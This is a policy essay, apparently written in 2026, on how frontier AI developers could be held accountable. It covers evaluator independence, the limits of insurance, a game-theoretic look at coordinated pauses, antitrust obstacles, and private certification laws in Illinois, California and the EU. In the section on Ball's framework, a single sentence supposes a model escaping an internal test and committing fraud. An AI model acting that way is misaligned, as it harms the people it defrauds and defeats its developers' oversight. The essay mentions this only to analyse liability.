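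Charitable funding avoids this problem, but in a small field the donors and the developers often know each other. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece, points out that one of METR's funders was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also puts Accenture's fee for evaluating Anthropic at $1 billion over five years, without giving a source. If that is right, the fee is large enough to make Accenture cautious about offending Anthropic. Legislation might not end evaluators' financial dependence on developers. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* says that developers could end up paying the evaluators' salaries under a bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress.

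Insurers also need many clients to make their total losses predictable. An insurer covering 50,000 businesses, each with a 2% chance of a $100,000 claim in a given year, can expect to pay about $100 million a year, and in most years the total will be within a few million of that. If it covers five developers, each with a 2% chance of a $1 billion claim, the average is still $100 million, but it will pay nothing in about 90% of years and at least $1 billion in the rest. It also learns very little from years without claims about whether the 2% estimate was right. Because the developers use similar methods, one flaw could produce several claims at once.

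### Why developers have an advantage in court

Law professor Marc Galanter's 1974 paper *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* explains how frequent litigants gain an advantage even when judges are fair. It distinguishes "repeat players", such as insurance companies, from "one-shotters", such as an injured driver. A repeat player can anticipate disputes and write its contracts accordingly. It has specialist lawyers and a reputation for toughness that helps it in negotiations. It can also accept a loss in one case to do better across all of them, so it can consider the legal rule at stake as well as the money.

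Suppose a family sues a developer for $5 million and has a 60% chance of winning. The claim is worth $3 million to the family, before legal costs. If losing would also set a precedent that adds $200 million to the cost of later cases, the developer's expected loss is $123 million. Any settlement between those figures leaves both sides better off, so they will probably settle. The developer can then go to trial in a case it expects to win, ideally one with an unsympathetic claimant and weak evidence. Over time, the precedents come disproportionately from the developer's best cases. The Character.AI settlements ended the litigation before any appeals court could rule on whether a chatbot is a product, which fits this pattern but doesn't prove it, because most injury cases settle anyway.

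Galanter called his argument speculation, and the evidence since then is mixed. Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues (1987) examined a century of decisions by American state supreme courts and found that stronger parties had only a small advantage. But they could not count the cases the stronger parties had settled, where much of the advantage should lie.

Claimants can become repeat players too. A few law firms bring many of the suits against OpenAI and learn from each one. But a lawyer has to tell her client about a good settlement offer, and the client is free to accept it and give up the chance of a precedent. State attorneys general are better placed to hold out for a ruling. Concentration also helps claimants in one way, because if one of them wins an important appeal, lawyers can use the precedent against every developer in the industry.

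### When a competitor takes the work

A developer that refuses a dangerous project may only send it to a competitor. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department within hours of Anthropic's break with it. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making anyone safer, because it can't slow the others down.

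A refusal would be much more powerful if all the frontier developers joined in, because the customer would have no comparable supplier left. That would be nearly impossible to arrange in an industry of 200 companies, where 19,900 pairs of companies would need to trust each other. With five companies, there are only ten pairs.

### A game with five developers

A simple game shows what a contract between five developers would have to do. Each developer can pause or race. If all five race, each gets 0, and if all five pause, each gets 1, because they avoid a shared danger. A developer that races while the other four pause gets 3, and one that pauses while the other four race gets −4.

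If the other four pause, a developer gets 3 by racing and 1 by pausing. If the other four race, it gets 0 by racing and −4 by pausing. Racing is better in both cases, so a selfish developer would break a plain pledge whatever it expected the others to do. All five would race and get 0, even though each would get 1 if they all paused.

A contract can change this by taking effect only after enough developers have signed. The table assumes for now that developers keep whatever promise is in force.

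| Arrangement | All four others join: join / stay out | None of the others joins: join / stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pledge | 1 / 3 | −4 / 0 |
| Contract that needs five signatures | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Contract that needs four signatures | 1 / 3 | 0 / 0 |

If the contract takes effect only when all five developers sign, a developer can gain by signing and cannot lose. If anyone refuses, the contract has no effect and the signatories can go on racing, as they would have without it. If everyone signs, each gets 1 instead of 0. Crowdfunding sites use the same principle when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

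The drawback is that each developer has a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, needs ratification by 44 named countries and has still not taken effect because several of them have not ratified it. A developer could also use its veto to extract concessions. The other four developers would gain 4 between them from the contract, so the last to sign could demand concessions worth nearly that much.

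Lowering the trigger to four removes the veto but rewards a hold-out. If the other four sign, the contract binds them, and the fifth gets 3 by staying out instead of 1 by joining. Every developer would like to be the fifth, so each may wait for the others. The game doesn't specify what the four signatories get when one competitor races, but if it is less than 0, the fourth developer would do better not to sign. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an evaluator contract that would start after an unspecified number of signatures. A lower number would make it easier to start but less safe to join. The parties could fix this by ending the pause if an outsider trains a model above a stated size, or by getting cloud providers to make staying out less profitable.

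Even a five-signature contract needs a penalty, because once everyone has signed and paused, a developer that secretly races gets 3 instead of 1. As with the evaluators' stop clause, the expected penalty must exceed the gain, which is 2 here. If the developer has a 50% chance of having to pay, the penalty must be more than 4.

If the developers play repeatedly, the threat of renewed racing can help deter breaches. Suppose each round lasts three months and everyone races forever after a breach. A developer that cheats gets 3 once and then nothing, while one that keeps its word gets 1 every round and is ahead after the fourth. But if a three-month lead is enough to win the race for good, the threat of later racing won't deter a breach.

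These payoffs are invented, and real developers are not identical. The leader may welcome a pause that preserves its lead, while a company in fifth place may see it as a commitment to stay behind. The game also leaves out the public, which has the most to lose.

### When would such a contract be illegal?

A contract that takes effect only when all the competitors sign is an agreement between competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as automatically illegal, or illegal "per se". They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

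Felstead applies this law to four ways of pausing:

- If each developer decides alone to pause, there is little risk, because section 1 requires an agreement.
- If the developers sign a contract with each other to pause, there is a considerable risk that a court will treat it as a limit on output and condemn it automatically.
- If each signs separately with the same auditor and pauses when anyone's model fails, the arrangement may still work like a limit on output. But objective tests and an independent auditor would give the developers an arguable case for the rule of reason.
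- If a law requires the pause, obeying it doesn't violate antitrust law.

Felstead also identifies a possible problem with an older promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but assisting would need the other company's consent, and that could amount to an agreement to restrict output.

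A good motive offers limited protection under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would make buildings unsafe. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In 1990 the Court ruled against a boycott by lawyers in Washington, D.C., who refused to take cases for poor defendants until the city raised their pay, even though better pay might have improved the defence those clients got. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* therefore advises that the form of an agreement matters a lot. A court would view a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, much more favourably than a promise to slow down together.

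The developers' best argument is probably that a pause would help competition in the long run, for instance because customers won't buy AI agents they can't trust. *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) is a weak comparison. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to college football because the teams couldn't offer a league without agreeing on some rules, but AI developers already sell their products without an agreement to pause.

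An illegal contract would also fail to deter cheating. American courts won't enforce a promise that the Sherman Act forbids, so nobody could collect the penalty, and developers would again have an incentive to cheat. Customers could sue as well, and antitrust claimants recover three times their losses.

### Standards and review letters

Competitors often agree on safety standards, and American law gives this some protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and to organisations that develop standards. Those that notify the government in advance face only ordinary damages. But the protection for standards covers the organisation, not the participating companies. The Act's definition of a joint venture also generally excludes agreements that restrict the parties' other research, as a pause would.

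Courts watch for safety standards that are meant to shut out competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members to vote down a plastic alternative. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that they could be liable under antitrust law. A capability threshold that covered only one company's next model would attract the same suspicion.

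Developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Neither stops customers or state attorneys general from suing. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that courts may still find the agencies' guidance persuasive. It also discusses a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies they could share technical details of cybersecurity threats. It considers the statement a useful template for sharing AI model vulnerabilities, but the statement doesn't resolve whether companies can coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

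The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and there has been no general guidance since. The old guidelines had a safety zone for most collaborations whose members had no more than 20% of the market. AI Central reports that one group has proposed a 25% limit for research in the replacement guidelines. A contract that all the leading developers have to sign would exceed both limits, because Menlo estimates that Anthropic alone has more than 25% of the market.

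### European law

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". Such agreements are void, and the European Commission can fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The carmakers had agreed to make their cars less clean than they could have been, whereas AI developers would be pausing to make their models safer, but their agreement would also limit technical development.

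Article 101 does have an explicit exception for agreements that improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than is indispensable, and do not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to let the makers of nearly all European washing machines stop producing their least efficient models, counting the environmental benefits to society. AI developers could argue that a pause on training larger models would similarly leave them free to compete on price and on products built with existing models. They would find it harder to show that a pause is indispensable if each company could test its own models without one. European law therefore seems more open to safety arguments than American law, but the developers would need to satisfy both.

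### What developers and officials said in 2026

In July 2026, senior employees of several developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked for government support for a global slowdown. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support, and he mentioned possible antitrust waivers in a footnote. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had already been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

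Officials were unenthusiastic. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He was considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity guidance and offered to meet any developer with a concern, but Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* quotes him as saying that none had asked. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the division under President Biden, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

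Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried earlier in the year to include a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

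Most of the antitrust experts polled in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. One thought the *Professional Engineers* case arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety against competition at all. If so, guidance could clarify which agreements count as joint safety work, but it could not authorise a true pause. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing routes leave developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

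On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action in a California federal court against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly Musk's xAI). The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the public exchange that followed Amodei's essay, and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Companies can generally lobby together for a law without breaching antitrust rules, even if the law would restrict competition.

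The subscribers will have to prove an agreement existed. Praising a competitor's essay isn't obviously a commitment to do anything, and in his footnote, Amodei treats the most sensitive coordination as still needing government help. The subscribers must also show that they got less for their money, which is difficult if the models kept improving. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to separate it (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). Even if the suit fails, it gives every developer's lawyers a reason to advise against signing anything that looks like a pause.

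### Developers outside the contract

A contract between the five leading American developers would not bind Chinese companies, smaller American ones, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model. How long the five could pause before outsiders caught up depends on how far behind the outsiders are. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In October 2025 it had estimated that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, lagged by about three months on average. Both estimates are older than the current models and rest on benchmark scores. Developers can train specifically for benchmarks, so the real gap may be larger.

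On those figures, a three-month pause for testing would use up much of the five's lead over open-weight models but leave them ahead of most Chinese ones. A one-year pause would probably leave them behind both. The five may be able to pause somewhat longer than the figures suggest, because followers learn from the leaders' published research and train on their models' answers, and would have less to copy during a pause. Even so, the payoff of 1 for a joint pause would shrink every month, and the parties would need a fixed end date or a clause that releases them when an outsider gets too close.

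Chinese developers look unlikely to sign at the moment. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead over China, and the state newspaper China Daily, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, dismissed his plan as a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Even if they did sign, an American court would have trouble collecting a penalty from a company whose assets are in China. An arbitration clause would help, because China has joined the New York Convention on enforcing arbitration awards.

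The five could instead pressure outsiders through suppliers, because almost everyone needs chips from TSMC or computers from a handful of cloud companies. A supplier that independently requires safety tests from all its customers faces fairly low legal risk. If the five jointly asked it to cut off a competitor that had refused to sign, they would risk a second antitrust claim, this time for a group boycott. Suppliers also cannot cut off a model whose weights are already on other people's computers.

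## Should private governance supplement public regulation or replace it?

Developers that agree to pause together risk an antitrust claim, and no contract binds a competitor that refuses to sign. A legislature can remove both obstacles without supervising the developers itself, by giving private bodies legal authority to set standards or check compliance. The main designs differ in whether developers must take part and in what they get for doing so.

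### Ball's licensed certifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme for developers. A government commission would license several private organisations with technical expertise and independence from the industry, and each would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer would choose one of these organisations, undergo an annual audit and receive a certificate. In return, it would gain a safe harbour, meaning that people injured by someone else's misuse of its model could not sue it in tort.

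The protection would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as fraud committed by a model that escapes from an internal test. Hugging Face could therefore still sue OpenAI over the July break-in. The protection also would not block claims under statutes, including consumer protection laws.

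The meaning of "misuse" would probably cause many disputes. OpenAI blamed Adam Raine's death on his "misuse" of ChatGPT, and a certified developer would have a reason to describe almost any injury that way. A court would still have to decide whether misuse or bad product design caused the injury.

Ball also suggests weaker versions. The full protection could apply only to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. Alternatively, courts could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the claimant proves otherwise.

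### Regulatory markets

Ball's scheme draws on an older idea from Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their "regulatory market", the government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must hire one of these regulators, but they can choose which one and switch. A regulator that finds a cheaper way to reach the government's target, perhaps by using AI to monitor AI, should win more clients. England regulates lawyers somewhat similarly. A public board oversees several professional regulators, and some firms that handle property sales can choose between two of them.

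A regulatory market needs results that the government can measure. Officials could judge a regulator of self-driving cars by the number of crashes per million miles, but catastrophes caused by frontier AI, such as pandemics, would be too rare to use in the same way. If the target were a yearly chance of catastrophe below one in 10,000, ten years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the regulator had met it. The government would have to assess the regulator's methods instead, which takes much of the expertise the private regulators were supposed to supply.

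*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) recommends regulatory markets alongside public registers of frontier models and autonomous AI agents. Before deploying a frontier model, a developer would have to tell the government about the model's size, training data, tests and known risks, but the model would not have to pass any test. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model. Officials could then quickly stop most business use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration, even if its developer was foreign. Suspension would work less well for models whose weights people have already downloaded.

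### Mandatory audits in Illinois

Illinois made private audits compulsory in 2026 with Senate Bill 315. Like the laws in California and New York, the act requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. From January 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor will assess the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the act. The developer must hand over unredacted documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says that the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, which cannot depend on the result.

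The developer must publish a summary of the findings, and the state's attorney general can read the report. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit in SB 315 as a move from self-reporting to verification. But the law firm Akerman points out that the act doesn't let Illinois decide which models are acceptable. Auditors mainly check whether developers follow their own rules. If a developer's framework allowed a release after two days of testing, the auditor could confirm that the testing had lasted two days and find nothing wrong.

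### What California enacted

California's Senate Bill 813 initially resembled Ball's proposal but became law without a safe harbour. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private certifiers, and certification would have been a defence to any claim for injury or property damage except one for intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier, and Ball was a fellow there.

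The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) that the defence would protect careless companies. In its example, a company notices serious faults in the certified AI that drives its cars, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The family could not sue the company or the developer. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. That would probably have changed little, because a claimant in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness.

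The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither protection. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. A developer can show its audit to a jury, and the claimant can argue that the audit was poor. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of claimants' lawyers, had told senators that courts could already do much the same.

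Under the new law, private bodies called independent verification organisations can assess the risks of AI systems using methods they propose themselves. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate them. By January 2028, the agency must publish its criteria and a procedure for suspending organisations that have, for example, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. The organisations can charge the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. Developers don't have to hire one, and the law doesn't let the organisations block a release.

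A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, covers anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with California's AI laws. From January 2029, these auditors must register with the same agency. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars them from auditing their own work, or from assigning anyone who was responsible for the audited activity at the company in the past 12 months. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer it to the attorney general. The auditor gives its report to the company, and neither has to publish it. Registration doesn't protect the audited company from lawsuits.

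Neither law has had time to show results. Senate Bill 813 does not take effect until 1 January (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*), so no organisation holds the designation yet. Illinois's first mandatory audits could begin a year before California requires auditors to register.

Congress may go further than either state. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. A federal centre would license the verification organisations, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year. The organisations would assess whether a developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. The centre could refer problems to the US attorney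 general.

### The EU's code of practice

In the EU, a voluntary code supplements binding duties. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Independent experts consulted developers and others to write a code of practice that sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta has the same legal duties but must use other means to show the European Commission that it meets them.

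The code generally requires signatories to let independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. Signing makes it easier to show compliance, and the Commission can take a company's commitments into account when it sets a fine. But signing doesn't protect a developer from claims by people it injures. New EU rules also treat software as a product for liability purposes if a company puts it on the market after 9 December 2026, which should make some injury claims easier.

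| Design | Must developers take part? | What private bodies do | Public oversight | Protection from injury claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's framework | No | Set standards and certify developers | Licensing commission | Yes, for misuse by others |
| Regulatory market | Yes, but they choose the regulator | Find ways to meet public targets | Government licenses the regulators | Not part of the basic design |
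| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Audit compliance with the act | Attorney general | None |
| California SB 813 | No | Assess risks | Government Operations Agency | None |
| EU code | No, but the duties behind it are binding | Test some models | European Commission | None |

### Who pays under a safe harbour?

A safe harbour replaces a court's review after an injury with a private body's review beforehand. Ball's basic argument is that an audit can prevent harm, whereas a lawsuit usually comes too late. Courts also review very few injuries, because most cases settle or are dismissed. When cases reach trial, juries can award very different sums for similar injuries.

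Ball compares AI to the telephone network and electricity. Victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company, and electricity suppliers aren't liable for crimes committed with electricity. AI has so many uses that making developers pay for every misuse would be like charging them for the harms of civilisation. Claimants also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on Anthropic's models. Someone injured by a business's use of Manus would find Anthropic the easiest target, even if Anthropic was barely to blame.

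The comparison with telephones is weaker than it looks because an AI model may write the fraudster's words, while a phone company only carries them. The model's developer can also train it to refuse.

Suppose the model that helped an intruder shut down a hospital had a valid certificate. A patient died, and the family's loss is $10 million. Nobody can find the intruder, and the hospital took reasonable care. The table shows who bears the loss, assuming the family can prove how careful the developer was and that any carelessness caused the death.

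| Rule | Developer was careful | Developer was careless | Developer was grossly negligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law | Family | Developer | Developer |
| Ball's full safe harbour | Family | Family | Developer |
| SB 813, March 2025 version | Family | Family | Family |
| SB 813 as enacted | Family | Developer | Developer |

Ball's safe harbour changes the result only when the developer was careless but not grossly careless. Most successful negligence claims are of this kind.

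Potential victims could still be better off as a group if certification prevented enough accidents. Suppose a patient's death causes a family a $10 million loss, and the family has a 40% chance of winning that amount in court. Ball estimates that only about half of the money from tort cases reaches victims, with the rest going to lawyers and administration. The family would then receive $2 million on average, leaving $8 million of its loss uncovered. Under the safe harbour, all $10 million would be uncovered, so certification would have to reduce the number of such deaths by more than 20% to leave potential victims better off. That seems achievable for a good certifier, but any deaths that result from the developer dropping precautions once it no longer fears a lawsuit count against the reduction. Preventing other deaths also doesn't compensate the family of a patient who still dies.

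A compensation fund could help that family. Ball cites the American scheme for vaccine injuries, which pays victims without a lawsuit and delivers about 85% of its money to them. His proposal has no such fund, but developers could pay into one as a condition of receiving the safe harbour.

The family might also try to sue the certifier. In 1969 a California appeals court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. That case may not help the family, because the woman had bought the shoes because of the seal and the patient had probably never heard of the model. A statute could make certifiers liable to victims and require them to carry insurance, which would also give them a reason to be strict.

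A safe harbour's effect on safety research is hard to predict. A certified developer might look for risks more willingly, because it would have less to fear from what it found. The Senate committee expected the first version of Senate Bill 813 to discourage such research. If a company investigated a certified system and found a danger, it might seem to have caused later injuries intentionally, so not investigating would carry less legal risk.

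### Would developers choose lenient certifiers?

The Senate committee also predicted a race to the bottom, because certifiers would compete for the business of the companies they judge. Credit-rating agencies are the usual example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, so a bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could go to another. According to the official US inquiry into the crisis, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

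More competition may have made credit ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied company ratings as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In the industries where Fitch grew, ratings rose and predicted defaults less accurately. This finding challenges Ball and Hadfield, who both count on competition to improve private regulators.

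Under Ball's proposal, the commission could revoke a certifier's licence if the certifier's negligence came to light after a disaster. Every developer it had certified would then lose its safe harbour, including those that had no part in the disaster. A careful developer would therefore avoid a lax certifier.

This threat would be less convincing in an industry with only a few developers. A commission would hesitate to revoke a licence if doing so might expose half the industry to lawsuits. Accounting provides a precedent. The large audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron, though the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. That left four large firms. In 2005, prosecutors made a deal with one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters instead of putting it on trial, and many observers thought they feared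 losing another firm. A developer would also struggle to tell whether its certifier was lenient with a competitor, because it could not see the competitor's confidential audit.

Stopping developers from choosing their auditors would probably be more effective. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Factories normally hired and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

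AI auditors face much the same conflict of interest as auditors who measure smoke, though judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon is far harder. The Illinois and California laws limit how developers pay auditors but let developers choose them. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic suggested paying evaluators with government money or from a pooled fund. That would help with payment, but an evaluator might still be lenient with a developer that could replace it.

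### Expertise, speed and a single standard

Supporters think private bodies can hire experts and revise standards faster than a government agency can. A group of academics and civil society experts who backed Senate Bill 813 argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional regulators to forecast what it will do. Ball adds that certifiers could specialise, for example in open-weight models or in start-ups that build agents on other companies' models.

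There are few experts for certifiers or the government to hire. When the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups opposed an earlier version of Assembly Bill 1405, they called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". Many of the people qualified to work for a certifier would come from the developers and might still own shares in them. Ball suggests making them sell those shares and limiting the proportion of a certifier's staff who have worked in the industry. The government also needs its own experts, or it will struggle to judge whether a certifier is good or merely persuasive.

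Private certifiers could also give developers one standard across the United States, because the same organisation can work in every state. But a certificate is useful only in states that recognise it. If California had enacted a safe harbour, it might not have protected a developer from a suit under Texas law. TechNet, a trade group, warned that Ohio and Connecticut were already considering their own schemes, with different rules. Under Senate Bill 813, California's agency must, where practicable, accept audits prepared for similar requirements elsewhere, which should reduce some duplication. Only Congress could impose a single standard, and Ball would prefer a federal law for that reason.

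### Who wants to replace regulation, and who doesn't

Few participants in this debate want private rules alone as a permanent solution. The White House Accord comes closest to that in practice, and some critics of new legislation lean the same way. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, for example, warned legislators against settling too early which rules AI companies should follow and who should certify them. The warning is reasonable because a bad standard can be hard to remove, but developers can abandon private rules too easily, as Anthropic's withdrawn pause pledge showed.

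Rosenbacke and colleagues see private contracts as a step towards law. Anthropic held a similar view in 2024, when it argued that companies, governments and academics should experiment with outside testing before legislators made it compulsory. Its agreement with METR has since provided some useful evidence, including a dispute over redactions that showed legislators a problem a statute would need to address. Gantt objects that temporary private rules reduce the pressure for a statute. Illinois is a modest counterexample. It passed its audit requirement while developers were already publishing voluntary frameworks, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

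Ball, Hadfield and the backers of Senate Bill 813 want private bodies to work under a statute. Their evidence comes mostly from other industries, since no AI scheme of this kind has run long enough to produce results. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that private auditors can work well under public rules, and the credit-rating agencies show how badly private reviewers can fail when clients choose them. Ball's proposal would replace more public law than the others, because it would remove some injury claims that people can bring now.

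Others want binding public rules first. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity told senators in 2025 that the state should simply regulate AI like other products that can cause substantial harm. Gantt reaches a similar conclusion on democratic grounds. Amodei's June 2026 plan for aviation-style regulation would also start with a statute, requiring qualified outsiders to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

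Aviation is an imperfect model for purely public regulation, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work. Boeing staff did so for the 737 Max, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. But the FAA had kept the power to ground the plane and used that power three days after the second crash. By contrast, an auditor in Illinois or California that found a similar danger in an AI model could only report it.
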